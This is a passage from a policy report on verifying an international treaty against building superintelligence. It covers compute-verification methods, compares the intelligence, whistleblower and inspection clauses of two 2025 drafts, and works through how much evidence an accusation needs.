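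Intelligence would therefore still matter. Scher and Thiergart list many kinds, including thermal images, instruments that detect underground construction, financial records, intercepted communications and cyber operations. Governments could also track the hundreds or thousands of experts able to work on frontier models or advanced chips, to check that none had joined a secret project. National agencies would do most of this work, though an international body would help track the materials and machines used to make chips.

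Scher and Thiergart's entry for human intelligence covers spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities. That grouping is useful for comparing sources of information, but an agency's rules should separate interviews from spying, because interviews under a treaty are open and have the state's consent, while spying is covert. Scher and Thiergart also mention cyber espionage as a way to steal another country's model and test it if no secure method of testing is available, but they do not specify who would steal it. An agency caught doing so would probably lose its access to every data centre in the country.

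Harack and colleagues give intelligence a narrower role. In their view, satellites and spies can show roughly what a rival is building and make it riskier for a state to leave a site off its declaration. But these sources cannot reliably track every computation in a rival's data centres, so checking those computations requires the rival's cooperation. Baker and colleagues think intelligence services could help with every part of verification, including at declared sites. However, they deliberately set aside which organisations should do the verifying, so they do not settle whether a verification agency could ask intelligence services for help.

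### Checking a claim without seeing the data

Cooperation would be easier to accept if inspectors could confirm what a data centre had done without learning how. Harack and colleagues outline two approaches. One uses security features in the AI chips, and the other adds simple recording devices to the network that connects the chips. Both need a neutral data centre, which the parties to the agreement build and guard together.

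The method relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Nobody can work out the data from the string, and the owner cannot later pass off different data as the original, because they cannot find any that produces the same string.

With the recording devices, and with the partial reruns that Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe, a check could work like this.

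1. Both sides examine the developer's data centre and the recording devices. Cameras and seals then guard against later changes.
2. While the chips work, the devices calculate commitments to the data passing between them, including code and model weights. The inspector receives the strings, and the developer keeps the data.
3. The developer declares what the chips were doing, for example training a particular model with a particular amount of computing.
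4. The inspector picks some parts of the record at random. The developer sends the data for those parts, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre.
5. Computers there calculate the strings again. If they match the originals, the developer has supplied the data that the chips really used.
6. The same computers rerun those parts of the work to see whether they give the declared result. They can also run tests that the inspector has prepared in secret, such as a test for a dangerous capability.
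7. The inspector learns whether the developer passed. The data does not leave the building.

The inspector then adds up the computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the checks confirm that permitted work used 6.9 million, 300,000 are unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs 2,000 chips for 60 days, or 2.88 million chip-hours, this data centre cannot have done it alone, but ten data centres with the same gap could have done it together. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds for each check lower than the treaty's real limit, so that several small gaps do not add up to a violation.

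Under this arrangement, a spy among the inspectors would receive only pass-or-fail results, and so would have much less to report home than the inspectors in Iraq did. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits of information, or 125 bytes, whereas the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

Even a single answer can still be sensitive, since a test might reveal whether a model had learned from the designs of a particular weapon. The inspected state could ask to see the tests first, but Baker and colleagues note that this would make cheating easier. Alternatively, the software could restrict the tests, for instance by letting them query a model but not read its weights. Inspectors would still have to enter the data centre to examine the equipment, so they would learn the centre's location and something about how the state protected it.

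The recording devices could themselves be spying equipment. This worry is plausible because American technicians reportedly hid interception equipment in the UN's camera links in Iraq. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use one simple, published design. The inspected state would scan the devices and take apart a random sample. It would also physically limit how much data the devices could send out, perhaps by keeping them off the internet.

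The main argument for separate devices is that they can be simple. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a state could never be sure what a rival had built into one. A recording device can use older and simpler chips, which the two sides might even manufacture together. The security features in existing AI chips have the advantage of already being in place, but such features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke into a certified Intel security chip in 2020. In 2024, researchers found 55 weaknesses in a group of Intel and AMD security technologies.

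The neutral data centre may be the hardest part, since secret data from rival powers would pass through it. Baker and colleagues propose splitting its security between the two sides. The verifying side would supply and protect the computers so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the room around them, search people as they left, limit outgoing data and perhaps block radio signals. Each side could then rely on its own guards instead of the other's, provided it believed that nobody could bribe them.

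### The sites no device is attached to

None of this equipment can find an undeclared data centre. A recording device covers only the chips it is connected to, and the neutral data centre can test only the data a developer sends.

Baker and colleagues explain that this gap matters because a cheating state needs only one way to escape detection, and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors have a 99% chance of detecting a violation at a declared site and a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. The state will build a hidden site, so the whole system has only about a 30% chance of catching it. Better equipment at declared sites would not raise that figure by itself. It would give cheating states more reason to hide, and so make the agency more dependent on tips about hidden sites.

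The equipment helps indirectly, because once inspectors have confirmed where most chips are and what they are being used for, fewer remain for a secret project. Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that block forbidden work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence. A hidden cluster of such chips would soon be useless even if nobody found it.

But the millions of chips already in use have no such lock. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could add one to older chips, but would first have to find them through declarations, intelligence operations and whistleblowers. Whoever issues the licences could also shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

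Privacy-preserving equipment also protects only the secrets of the state being checked. It lets that state prove something about its own computers without giving away its code, but it does not help a government that has a satellite picture of someone else's hidden site and does not want to reveal how good its satellite is.

### How long it would take

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and put into use. A "high" rating means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

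| Method | Time needed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, human sources, cyber operations | Under 1 year | High |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year | High |
| Inspectors counting chips | Under 1 year | High |
| Sensors that measure chips' power use or network traffic | 1 to 3 years | High |
| Rerunning parts of a declared computation | 1 to 5 years | Medium |
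| A data centre that both sides trust | 1 to 6 years | Medium |
| Secure processors in tamper-proof cases beside AI chips | 2 to 5 years | Medium |

They had low confidence in most of these figures, which they called quick estimates. The figures assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They measure time from the start of serious work, so delaying that work does not shorten them.

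Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the recording devices, which they think engineers might design, build and install after as little as several months of focused effort. This need not conflict with the table, because the devices are only one part of the system and the trusted data centre is likely to take longer. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but that states could do so after five years of serious effort. New security features in AI chips would also take several years, because factories would have to make the new chips and owners would have to replace their old ones.

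Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that states could get around both the chip features and the separate devices until research has advanced substantially. They think methods that depend on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but could not say how effective those methods would be.

An agreement signed quickly would therefore have to start with on-site inspectors, informants and national intelligence. These are the methods that most worry a government that fears espionage, and the equipment that might reassure it would come years later.

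## Two draft agreements of 2025 and their rules on intelligence

Two drafts from 2025 show how an AI treaty might govern the work of inspectors, informants and national intelligence services. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published in September on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create the ISIA. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would create the CTB.

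Both drafts are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations and require supervision of runs above 10^22. States would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and an undeclared cluster above this limit could fit in one room.

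According to the November draft, clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. It allows two years to register the smallest covered clusters, well past the 120-day deadline. A government with an undeclared cluster in the first year might therefore be slow rather than dishonest.

The September drafters say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law, so some of the gaps in their text may be oversights. MIRI kept much of the wording but moved most of the checking from the agency to the states.

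| Question | September treaty (ISIA) | November agreement (CTB) |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors declared data centres? | The ISIA | States, coordinated by the CTB |
| Who approves training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations? | The ISIA, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom can refuse |
| Who learns about these runs? | The ISIA alone, unless it finds a violation | The CTB, the United States and China |
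| Who interviews researchers and supplies resident auditors? | The ISIA | The United States and China |
| What does the Information Consolidation division do? | Receives intelligence from states | Receives it, and coordinates monitoring by states |
| Does the agency have its own intelligence service? | No, but no clause bans one | No, but no clause bans one |
| What counts as national technical means? | Satellite, aerial, cyber, signals and other remote sensing | The same |
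| What do whistleblowers get? | Protection from retaliation, secrecy and asylum | The same |
| Who sits on the Executive Council? | 15 states, including the Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China at first |
| Who approves a challenge inspection? | A majority of the council | The council by consensus |
| How soon must the host give access? | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
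| Who chooses the inspectors? | The inspected and requesting states both approve them | The same |
| How many challenge inspections can a state face? | 20 a year, unless a majority changes the limit | 20 a year, unless the council changes the limit by consensus |
| Must the agency pass on what it holds? | No general duty | Yes, all of it, to the United States and China |

### Why neither agency has spies

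In its notes to Article X, MIRI writes that requiring the CTB to have a self-sufficient intelligence capability strong enough to reassure states would be "unprecedented" and "unnecessary". MIRI argues that superintelligence would threaten every state, so all states already have a strong incentive to watch anyone who might build it. The September draft had given the same reasons for leaving the ISIA without such a capability.

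The point about precedent is fair, since none of the treaties behind the IAEA, the OPCW or the nuclear test ban created an intelligence service. The second reason is weaker, because a government that wants to know what a rival is hiding may not want to tell an agency, as the United States showed over Syria's reactor. The argument also depends on governments agreeing about the danger. A government that doubted the danger would have less reason to use its satellites to look for data centres.

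Neither draft expressly bans its agency from running an intelligence service or collecting information covertly. Most of the restraint comes from the principle of speciality, under which an international organization has only the powers its members give it, and neither draft gives its agency the power to spy. Both drafts let the Director-General create new technical divisions. A new division would have no new legal powers, but its staff could drift from analysis into collection, as UNSCOM's did.

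The notes to the September draft say that the ISIA relies on states for key intelligence. The notes to MIRI's draft add one word, saying that the CTB relies "primarily" on states. The rest could come from inspections and whistleblowers, so the added word does not necessarily imply that the CTB would spy.

Neither draft mentions covert tasking, and neither repeats in its Article III the IAEA's rule that staff may not take instructions from governments. These omissions matter most for the ISIA, which would draw its diplomats and technical experts from member countries, as UNSCOM did. Under the November agreement, many inspectors would openly work for the United States or China, so reporting to Washington would be part of an American inspector's job. This would remove the deception that helped discredit UNSCOM, but hosts would have to accept a foreign government's officials in their data centres.

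The drafters would give up little by expressly banning covert collection and covert tasking, since they already think the agency can do without an intelligence service.

### Hacking as a protected means of verification

Both AI drafts define national technical means, which the 1972 missile defence treaty did not do. Their definitions cover "cyber" and "signals" capabilities as well as satellites and aircraft. Both drafts also retain the treaty's promises not to interfere with lawful monitoring or deliberately conceal things from it.

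Suppose American technicians find Chinese software hidden in the network of a data centre in Texas, where it has been counting the chips in use. They would normally delete it. Article X forbids them to interfere with it if it operates lawfully, so their right to delete it depends on whether the hacking was lawful, which states disagree about. China could argue that copying data without causing harm does not violate sovereignty. The United States would find this awkward to answer because it has publicly backed some threshold of harm for such violations.

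The technicians would also have trouble telling what the software was for. A program that counts chips could be altered to copy a model's weights or damage the machines. Article XII of both drafts lists cyber sabotage among the measures states may take as a last resort against a project to build superintelligence. A state could later use its monitoring access to attack the same data centre, and neither draft gives the host a way to prevent this while still allowing the monitoring.

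The promise not to conceal raises a similar problem. Data centres routinely encrypt their traffic, which makes signals interception harder. An accuser might call this deliberate concealment, though a reasonable reader would see it as ordinary security. The AI drafts do not protect existing practices as the 1972 treaty did.

The definition does not cover human sources, since an informant is not a form of remote sensing. The ban on interference therefore does not stop a state from arresting a foreign spy, though the whistleblower clause might.

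### What the CTB may coordinate

Under the September treaty, the Information Consolidation division "will be ready to receive" what states find out. MIRI gave the same division a more active role, in which it "coordinates verification and monitoring activities" that states conduct with their own resources, including their intelligence services. The CTB sets standards and protocols for this work.

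Coordination could be as modest as keeping a shared list of sites, so that two governments do not photograph the same warehouse. It could also mean telling an intelligence service what to collect. MIRI's appendix on finding chips suggests sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use as much electricity as large data centres, to check that nobody has secretly converted them. Few states would object if a CTB analyst asked a government for a satellite picture of a smelter. But the agreement does not distinguish that request from a quiet one for the smelter's internal electricity records, which a national service might have to hack or bribe someone to get.

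Article X.4 provides an accidental safeguard. The CTB must give the United States and China all the information it "receives or generates", which would include its own requests. It could not secretly ask American intelligence to investigate a Chinese site, because China would be entitled to see the request. The safeguard does not protect other states. For example, the CTB could ask either power to investigate a site in Brazil, and Brazil would have no right to know.

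Both drafts also let the Executive Council ask states for more information before it decides on an inspection. This is a legitimate form of tasking, but neither draft requires the council to tell the suspected state about the request or limits how other governments may obtain the information.

In its appendix, MIRI is more careful about one covert method, sting operations in which police might pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. MIRI expects stings to help governments enforce the rules at home, but does not list them as a tool of international verification because stings across borders raise "significant sovereignty concerns". The same objection applies to much of what intelligence services do abroad, but the appendix puts no similar limit on that work.

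Both drafts also encourage states to look for dangerous AI work in countries outside the agreement, which have not consented to any monitoring.

### Training secrets in Washington and Beijing

Under either draft, if a Brazilian bank wanted to train a fraud-detection model on customer records using 5 × 10^22 operations, Brazil would have to report the run before it started. But the drafts differ sharply over what the agency may do with the secrets that states report to it.

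The September treaty requires the report to include the training code. ISIA staff may examine the data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what. The ISIA may not share information about the run unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives all members enough information to judge for themselves.

Under the November agreement, the report must also include the training data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. They may not take away data or storage devices, but the CTB shares information about the run with both governments. Brazil has no equivalent right to information about American or Chinese runs.

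Article X.4 widens this further, because the CTB "does not filter or withhold information" from the two powers and must provide them with information including declarations, reports and monitoring data. If the bank's code and customer records are part of Brazil's report, the CTB apparently has to send them to Washington and Beijing. Article IV, however, requires protections against copying and unauthorised disclosure.

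The CTB can also demand checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Under Article XIII, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Article X.4 has no exception for checkpoints. An official would probably treat Article XIII as an exception to Article X.4, since few developers would otherwise cooperate, but the drafters should have written that exception into the agreement.

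MIRI made the rule this broad because neither power is likely to trust an agency that can keep secrets from it, especially if it suspects that the other has influence over the staff. The September treaty protects developers better, but the powers would have to trust the ISIA. However, both drafts allow the Director-General to give detailed information to states or the public if this seems necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

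Either agency would be a target for spies, as the OPCW was in 2018. The Dutch government said that year that it had caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked near its headquarters in The Hague. Under Article X.4, spies could look for the CTB's files in two national capitals as well as at the agency itself.

### Whistleblowers and recruited sources

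Both drafts protect people who, in good faith, report hidden chips, undeclared data centres, forbidden training or similar violations. The protection covers employees, contractors and public officials, as well as their families and close associates. States may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for it, and confidentiality agreements cannot stop them from reporting. Other states must offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Both drafts include these clauses because neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor IAEA safeguards protect an informant from retaliation at home.

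A whistleblower can report to the agency or to any member state, so an engineer who tells another member state's intelligence officer about a hidden data centre has made a report. The drafts require the engineer to act in good faith, but not unprompted or unpaid. A recruited spy could therefore qualify as a whistleblower, and the spy's own government would have promised not to prosecute what it regards as espionage.

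Governments would find ways around such a promise. If the engineer had also passed on a military secret, prosecutors could bring charges over that and leave the data centre out of the case. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the charges were genuine.

The drafters saw part of this problem. They considered letting states pay whistleblowers but noted that this might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Article X itself promises "incentives" but does not specify them.

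The drafters have good reason to want whistleblowers to come forward. For international verification, MIRI's appendix rates whistleblower programmes as very useful for finding clusters of every listed size, down to 16 chips. It rates satellites and aircraft as very useful for clusters of 10,000 chips or more and somewhat useful at 1,000, but lists no use for them at 100. It rates human intelligence and interviews as somewhat useful at every size.

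### Getting inspectors to a suspected site

The challenge inspections are modelled on those in the chemical weapons treaty, but they need the council's approval, whereas an inspection under that treaty goes ahead unless its council blocks it.

Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* gives each of the 15 council members one vote, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council" to approve an inspection, which should mean eight votes. Eight of the ten elected members could therefore send inspectors into an American or Chinese building even if all five permanent members objected. Article III mentions only "a majority" and sets a quorum of two-thirds, so six votes would arguably be enough if only ten members were present. A suspected state that sits on the council may vote on whether to inspect it, which the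 chemical weapons treaty does not allow.

Once an inspection is called, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, much less time than the chemical weapons treaty allows. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The host could still delete records, but it would struggle to move hundreds of servers past the officials, assuming they can reach a remote site quickly.

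The host may have had much more than 24 hours' warning, since that period begins only after the council has decided. The September treaty gives the council 24 hours to seek consensus before it votes, though the clause seems to concern changes to technical rules. The November agreement sets no deadline for the council.

The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. This lets the inspected state keep out anyone it suspects of spying. The agency is supposed to work with states on lists of approved inspectors, but neither draft explains what happens if the inspected state rejects every inspector. The rule also leaves a gap when the council acts on the Information Consolidation division's own analysis, because there is then no requesting state to give the second approval.

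Article X has no managed access rules in either draft. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with the host's sensitive information and tell the council only what is pertinent to the agreement. A host with a military computing centre would probably want to know in advance which rooms and screens it could cover.

The limit of 20 inspections a year protects states from harassment, but the inspections could run out quickly. If tips about data centres were no better than UNSCOM's leads from aerial surveillance, about 90% of which turned out to have innocent explanations, 20 inspections would uncover about two real violations. The limit is the same for China and Luxembourg, although China has far more places to hide a cluster. The council could raise the limit by majority vote under the September treaty, whereas the United States and China would both have to agree under MIRI's version.

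### One report on a hidden site in China

To test the clauses on a single case, suppose an engineer in western China tells an Australian intelligence officer about a building that holds 2,000 H100 chips and does not appear in China's declaration. The chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts, far too little for satellites to detect reliably. They could complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 operations in about six days, by MIRI's figures. Australia, which has joined the November agreement but is not on its council, removes the engineer's name and sends the CTB a report with a floor plan and the date when the cooling equipment arrived.

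Australia wants the CTB to keep the report from China. Originator control, which lets the supplier of information decide who sees it, would allow this, but no article of the agreement provides for it. MIRI's notes to Article IX mention it as a practice that the CTB's Research Controls division "might adapt" to protect sensitive information. The Information Consolidation division must take "precautions" to protect state secrets, which is a much weaker promise than originator control.

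The engineer probably counts as a whistleblower because they told a member state about an undeclared data centre. China is not allowed to punish the engineer, and the CTB may reveal the engineer's identity only when this is "strictly necessary" and protective measures are in place.

Article X.4 then requires the CTB to give the United States and China everything it receives, so it sends China an unfiltered report on China's own hidden site. The report leaves out the source's name, but perhaps only a dozen people knew both the floor plan and the delivery date, so Chinese investigators could work out who had talked.

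A lawyer for the CTB could argue that the whistleblower rule overrides Article X.4 because it is more specific. A lawyer for China could answer that Article X.4 forbids any filtering, and that a disclosure the agreement requires cannot be unauthorised. The agreement has no clause that settles this. Even if the CTB's lawyer won, it is unclear how much of the report the CTB would have to remove to protect the engineer's identity, as the rule requires.

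Australia also asks for a challenge inspection. The council consists of the United States and China, and China refuses. The council has not called for an inspection, so the 24-hour period never begins, and China can take as long as it likes to move the chips. Australia could instead raise a formal concern under Article XI, but it would have to notify China directly. China would then have five days to explain itself, almost long enough to finish the six-day run.

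The engineer would have been safer using the CTB's anonymous reporting channel, because the CTB would not have had a name to pass on. The details of the report could still have revealed the engineer's identity.

Australia would probably avoid the CTB and give the report to the United States. Article X.4 requires the CTB to share what it knows but does not require the United States to share anything with it. A government friendly to China that had learned of a hidden American site could likewise report it to China. The CTB, which is supposed to consolidate information, would then miss the most sensitive reports, and a state that trusted neither power would have nowhere safe to send one.

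The September treaty handles this case better. The ISIA would have no duty to forward the report, and its analysts could give the council a summary that left out the floor plan. But China has a permanent seat, so it would see whatever the council saw. Eight votes would be enough to send inspectors, even if China objected.

MIRI could repair its draft by letting the CTB withhold a submission from the state it concerns. China might object that the CTB could then hold secret accusations against it, much as Iran complained about documents it was not allowed to have. The United States could make the same objection about reports on American sites. The conflict between these clauses therefore comes from more than careless drafting, since MIRI promised both the secrecy that suppliers want and the full access that the two powers want.

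### What consensus leaves to national intelligence

MIRI's council must reach consensus on every proactive decision, and no rule excludes a member from decisions about its own suspected sites. The United States and China can therefore each block an inspection on their own territory or on an ally's. This matters less for declared data centres, where every member accepts continuous checks. But each council member can also veto the CTB's decisions, which might include an order to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

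MIRI tried to make up for this by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, built on its existing intelligence services. MIRI believes both countries would insist on their own analysis anyway. The arrangement also suits countries that distrust each other, because a government that refuses inspectors still cannot easily block satellite surveillance.

It also means that for hidden sites in the two most important countries, the agreement would depend largely on spying. Much of the members' confidence in one another would rest on this spying, though the CTB would have no spies of its own.

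A power that found a hidden site would still need the other's consent before the council could order an inspection or declare a violation. Without that consent, it could act alone under Article XII on "credible evidence". It would normally start with measures such as sanctions, and could turn to sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The council would review any such action afterwards, but the state that acted would sit on the council and could presumably block a finding against itself.

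This threat might persuade an accused power to let inspectors in. It might also convince that power that its rival's intelligence services were choosing what to inspect, as Iran has come to believe of IAEA inspections.

Public discussion of the November draft has mostly concerned the length of the halt, the computing limits and the terms for withdrawal. MIRI does not appear to have revised the intelligence clauses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026, omits the draft articles and refers readers to the full report for them. It still lists leaks of sensitive information through verification among the plan's risks. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the CTB as a "neutral information consolidator" but omits the rule that the CTB must give the United States and China all the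 information it has.

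## How much corroboration an accusation needs

The imagined Australian report of 2,000 undeclared chips in China would come from one source, so the agency would want to compare it with whatever else it knew about the building before acting on it. The IAEA routinely makes such comparisons, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which IAEA methods could work for AI.

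### Three streams of information

The IAEA sorts its information about a country into three categories. The first is what the state reports, such as its stocks of nuclear material. The second is what inspectors and their instruments gather, including measurements, samples and camera footage. The third is everything else, including news, scientific papers, trade data, satellite pictures and tips from other governments.

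The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which responded to governments' worries about the use of foreign intelligence, reported that states submitted about 700,000 accounting entries a year. It described third-party information, which includes tips, as "a very small part" of the total information. Some of this third-party information had proved accurate, and some had not been credible.

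IAEA staff first validate each item of information by checking that it is accurate and internally consistent, then look for agreement or conflict with other items. For example, they can check a state's declared depleted uranium against a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines use the metal as shielding. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes the same order for tips, which staff validate and then corroborate.

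Most of this has an AI equivalent. States could report their chips and training runs. Inspectors could count chips, measure power use and rerun computations. The third stream would need little change, since journalists, customs offices and satellites cover data centres too. AI mostly lacks physical evidence like the uranium particles that inspectors found in Iran.

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools, for both model development and computing power, and considered how hard each would be to build, whether states would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. Krawec discussed three tools in detail and rated the overall feasibility of one as high, one as medium and one as low.

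An AI version of the IAEA's Open Source Information System received the high rating. The IAEA's system uses keywords about nuclear technology to collect news, papers, social media posts and other public material twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. The AI version could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without any government's consent.

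Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States already send the IAEA some trade data beyond what their agreements require. AI developers already describe new models in system cards, and they could similarly go further by publishing summaries of their computing use or the results of safety tests. Krawec thinks the threat of regulation might persuade them, but the scheme would still depend on their willingness.

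A hardware inventory, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states must submit, gets the low rating. Data centre operators would confidentially list their chips, servers, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound but impractical for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool today, not how much the tool would help test an accusation. The inventory would probably help most, because a tip about a hidden building is much more informative if the agency has a list that omits the building. An agreement like the two 2025 drafts would also remove the main obstacle to an inventory by requiring states to declare their clusters. A public database would be easier to start but would give the agency only one of the three streams. Krawec recommends using all three so that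 each can be checked against the others.

### Asking, inspecting and accusing

An agency that suspects a violation can ask the state for an explanation, inspect the site, or declare the state in violation. These actions call for different amounts of evidence.

The agency needs very little corroboration to ask a state a question. If a satellite picture shows new cooling equipment on a warehouse, the agency can ask what the equipment is for, even if the answer is probably innocent. The IAEA always begins by approaching the state, and says it can then resolve the concern in most cases. Depending on what it has learned, it may send a letter, inspect, or use the wider access that the Additional Protocol allows.

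An inspection disrupts the host's work and may expose secrets, so the agency should have a reason to suspect the particular site. But it should not need strong corroboration before it inspects, because an inspection is often the best way to get that evidence.

Before declaring a violation, which can lead to sanctions or worse, the agency should hear the state's answer and find evidence that does not depend on the original accuser. A refusal to admit inspectors can show that the state has broken its duty to give access, but it is much weaker evidence of what is in the building, since the government may be guarding an unrelated military secret. The agency should therefore keep a finding of obstruction separate from a finding that the state hid chips.

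Evidence also does not give an agency the right to enter a site. The Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA argued in its *Communication dated 5 March 2014* that having open-source information does not let the IAEA demand information or access beyond what a state's safeguards agreement provides for. Iran had an interest in saying so, but the legal point is sound. An AI agreement would therefore have to state which kinds of information can lead to an inspection.

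### What the 2025 drafts require

Both drafts do this in very broad terms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (September, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November, from MIRI) use the same key phrases but give the decisions to different people.

| Step | Evidence required in both drafts | Who decides, September | Who decides, November |
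|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | A "concern" | Any member state | Any member state |
| Hold a challenge inspection | "Credible information" | Council majority | Council consensus |
| Declare a violation | No standard given | Council majority | Council consensus |
| Take Protective Actions | "Credible evidence" | Any member state, with council review afterwards | Any member state, with council review afterwards |

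The first step works much as it does at the IAEA. A state that receives a concern must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A concern can be about an "ambiguous situation", so the accuser does not have to believe that anyone has cheated.

Article X requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" for an inspection. It does not define "credible" or require a second source. The article uses the same phrase for what a whistleblower must provide to receive protection, which suggests that one person's report could be enough. That is a reasonable standard for an inspection, provided the council considers how the person could have known.

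Article XII, which lets a single state take Protective Actions such as sabotage or military strikes, has a more serious gap. It requires only "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. "Evidence" may be meant to be stricter than "information", but neither draft explains the difference. The council does not have to declare a violation first, so a state could bomb a data centre on evidence the council had never seen.

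Under the drafts, Protective Actions must also be necessary and proportionate, and milder measures should come first except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but it does not have to publish its evidence. The council's review may come after the building has been destroyed.

The September treaty makes the accuser's task easier still, because it assumes that AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the training limits and lacks the ISIA's authorisation. An accuser would need evidence of the forbidden training, but not of what the developer meant to build. This avoids an argument about motives that nobody could settle. It also means a company that broke the limits to build a better translation program could in principle face the same response as a project to build superintelligence.

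### An example in odds

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much a second source adds. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 2% chance that a building is an undeclared data centre. Suppose also that each source is ten times more likely to report a data centre there if it exists than if it doesn't.

Suppose that of 5,000 buildings like this one, 100 are hidden data centres and 4,900 are not. A source that reports half of the data centres and 5% of the other buildings will report 50 data centres and 245 other buildings. Only 50 of its 295 reports, or about 17%, will be correct.

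The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. Each independent report multiplies the first number by ten.

| Reports received | Odds that the suspicion is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| Two, but the second repeats the first | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| Two independent reports | 100 to 49 | 67% |
| Three independent reports | 1,000 to 49 | 95% |

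One report would justify a question and perhaps an inspection, but the accusation would still probably be false. Two independent reports would make it more likely true than not, but a council that declared violations on that evidence would be wrong a third of the time. If the council mistook a repeat of the first report for a second independent one, it would put the chance of a violation at 67% when it was really 17%.

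The same calculation shows how far the probability should fall when an inspection finds nothing. Suppose inspectors visit after two independent reports and find no data centre. If they would have found a real one nine times in ten, the probability falls from 67% back to 17%. It stays above zero because the inspectors might have missed something or the owner might have moved the chips.

The starting figure matters as much as the reports, and it depends on the size of the site. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that the world had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, so an unfamiliar building of that size would stand out. A cluster of 16 H100 chips could be in far more places. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the total load of such a cluster, with cooling, at about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes use. About 943,000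 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

If 100 of those buildings held hidden clusters, the starting chance for any one of them would be about 0.01%. Three independent reports of the kind in the example would raise it only to about 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They say that as the forbidden cluster gets smaller, there are more candidate buildings and they are harder to tell apart.

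### When suppliers hide their sources

The number of independent sources behind an accusation is the hardest figure to establish. Outsiders could not tell how many supported the IAEA's 2011 findings on Iran. An agency's own analysts may not know either, because intelligence services often pass along one another's reports without saying where they came from.

A supplier can give some help without naming its source. The agency could ask whether the report came from a person, an intercepted message or a picture, when the source saw the building, and whether any of the material came from another government. If two governments describe a source who visited in the first week of March, the agency should suspect that this is the same person. A supplier might lie, but another government's answers or an inspection could expose the lie.

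Comparing the mistakes in two reports can also help show whether they have a common origin. Two honest witnesses will agree that a building has a blue gate if it has one, but they are much less likely to make the same mistake about its street number. A shared mistake therefore suggests a common origin, while small differences can suggest that the reports are independent. This comparison works best when the agency has the original material, as the IAEA did with the Niger letters, because an intelligence service's summary may leave out the mistakes.

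The agency can also test the first report by asking the second supplier about a detail in it, without revealing the answer. If the first report says the chips arrived through a rear loading bay, the agency can ask the second supplier how equipment enters the building. But the question reveals the agency's interest and may prompt the supplier to collect more information. The agency should therefore record such requests so it can later show that it did not covertly task anyone.

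If these tests don't show whether the reports are independent, the safest rule is to count them as one, though this will sometimes undervalue a good source. The agency could instead give the second report partial weight. If, given the first report, the second is only twice as likely to appear when the suspicion is true as when it is false, the probability in the example rises from 17% to 29%.

Sources that have never been in contact can also be wrong for the same reason. A satellite may show large cooling units on a roof while the electricity company's records show heavy use all day and night. Both observations fit a refrigerated warehouse as well as a data centre, so they do little to rule out the warehouse, even though they come from independent sources. A record of a server delivery to the address would do much more. Analysts should therefore ask which innocent explanation each new piece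 of evidence excludes, as well as who supplied it.

### What the agency can gather openly

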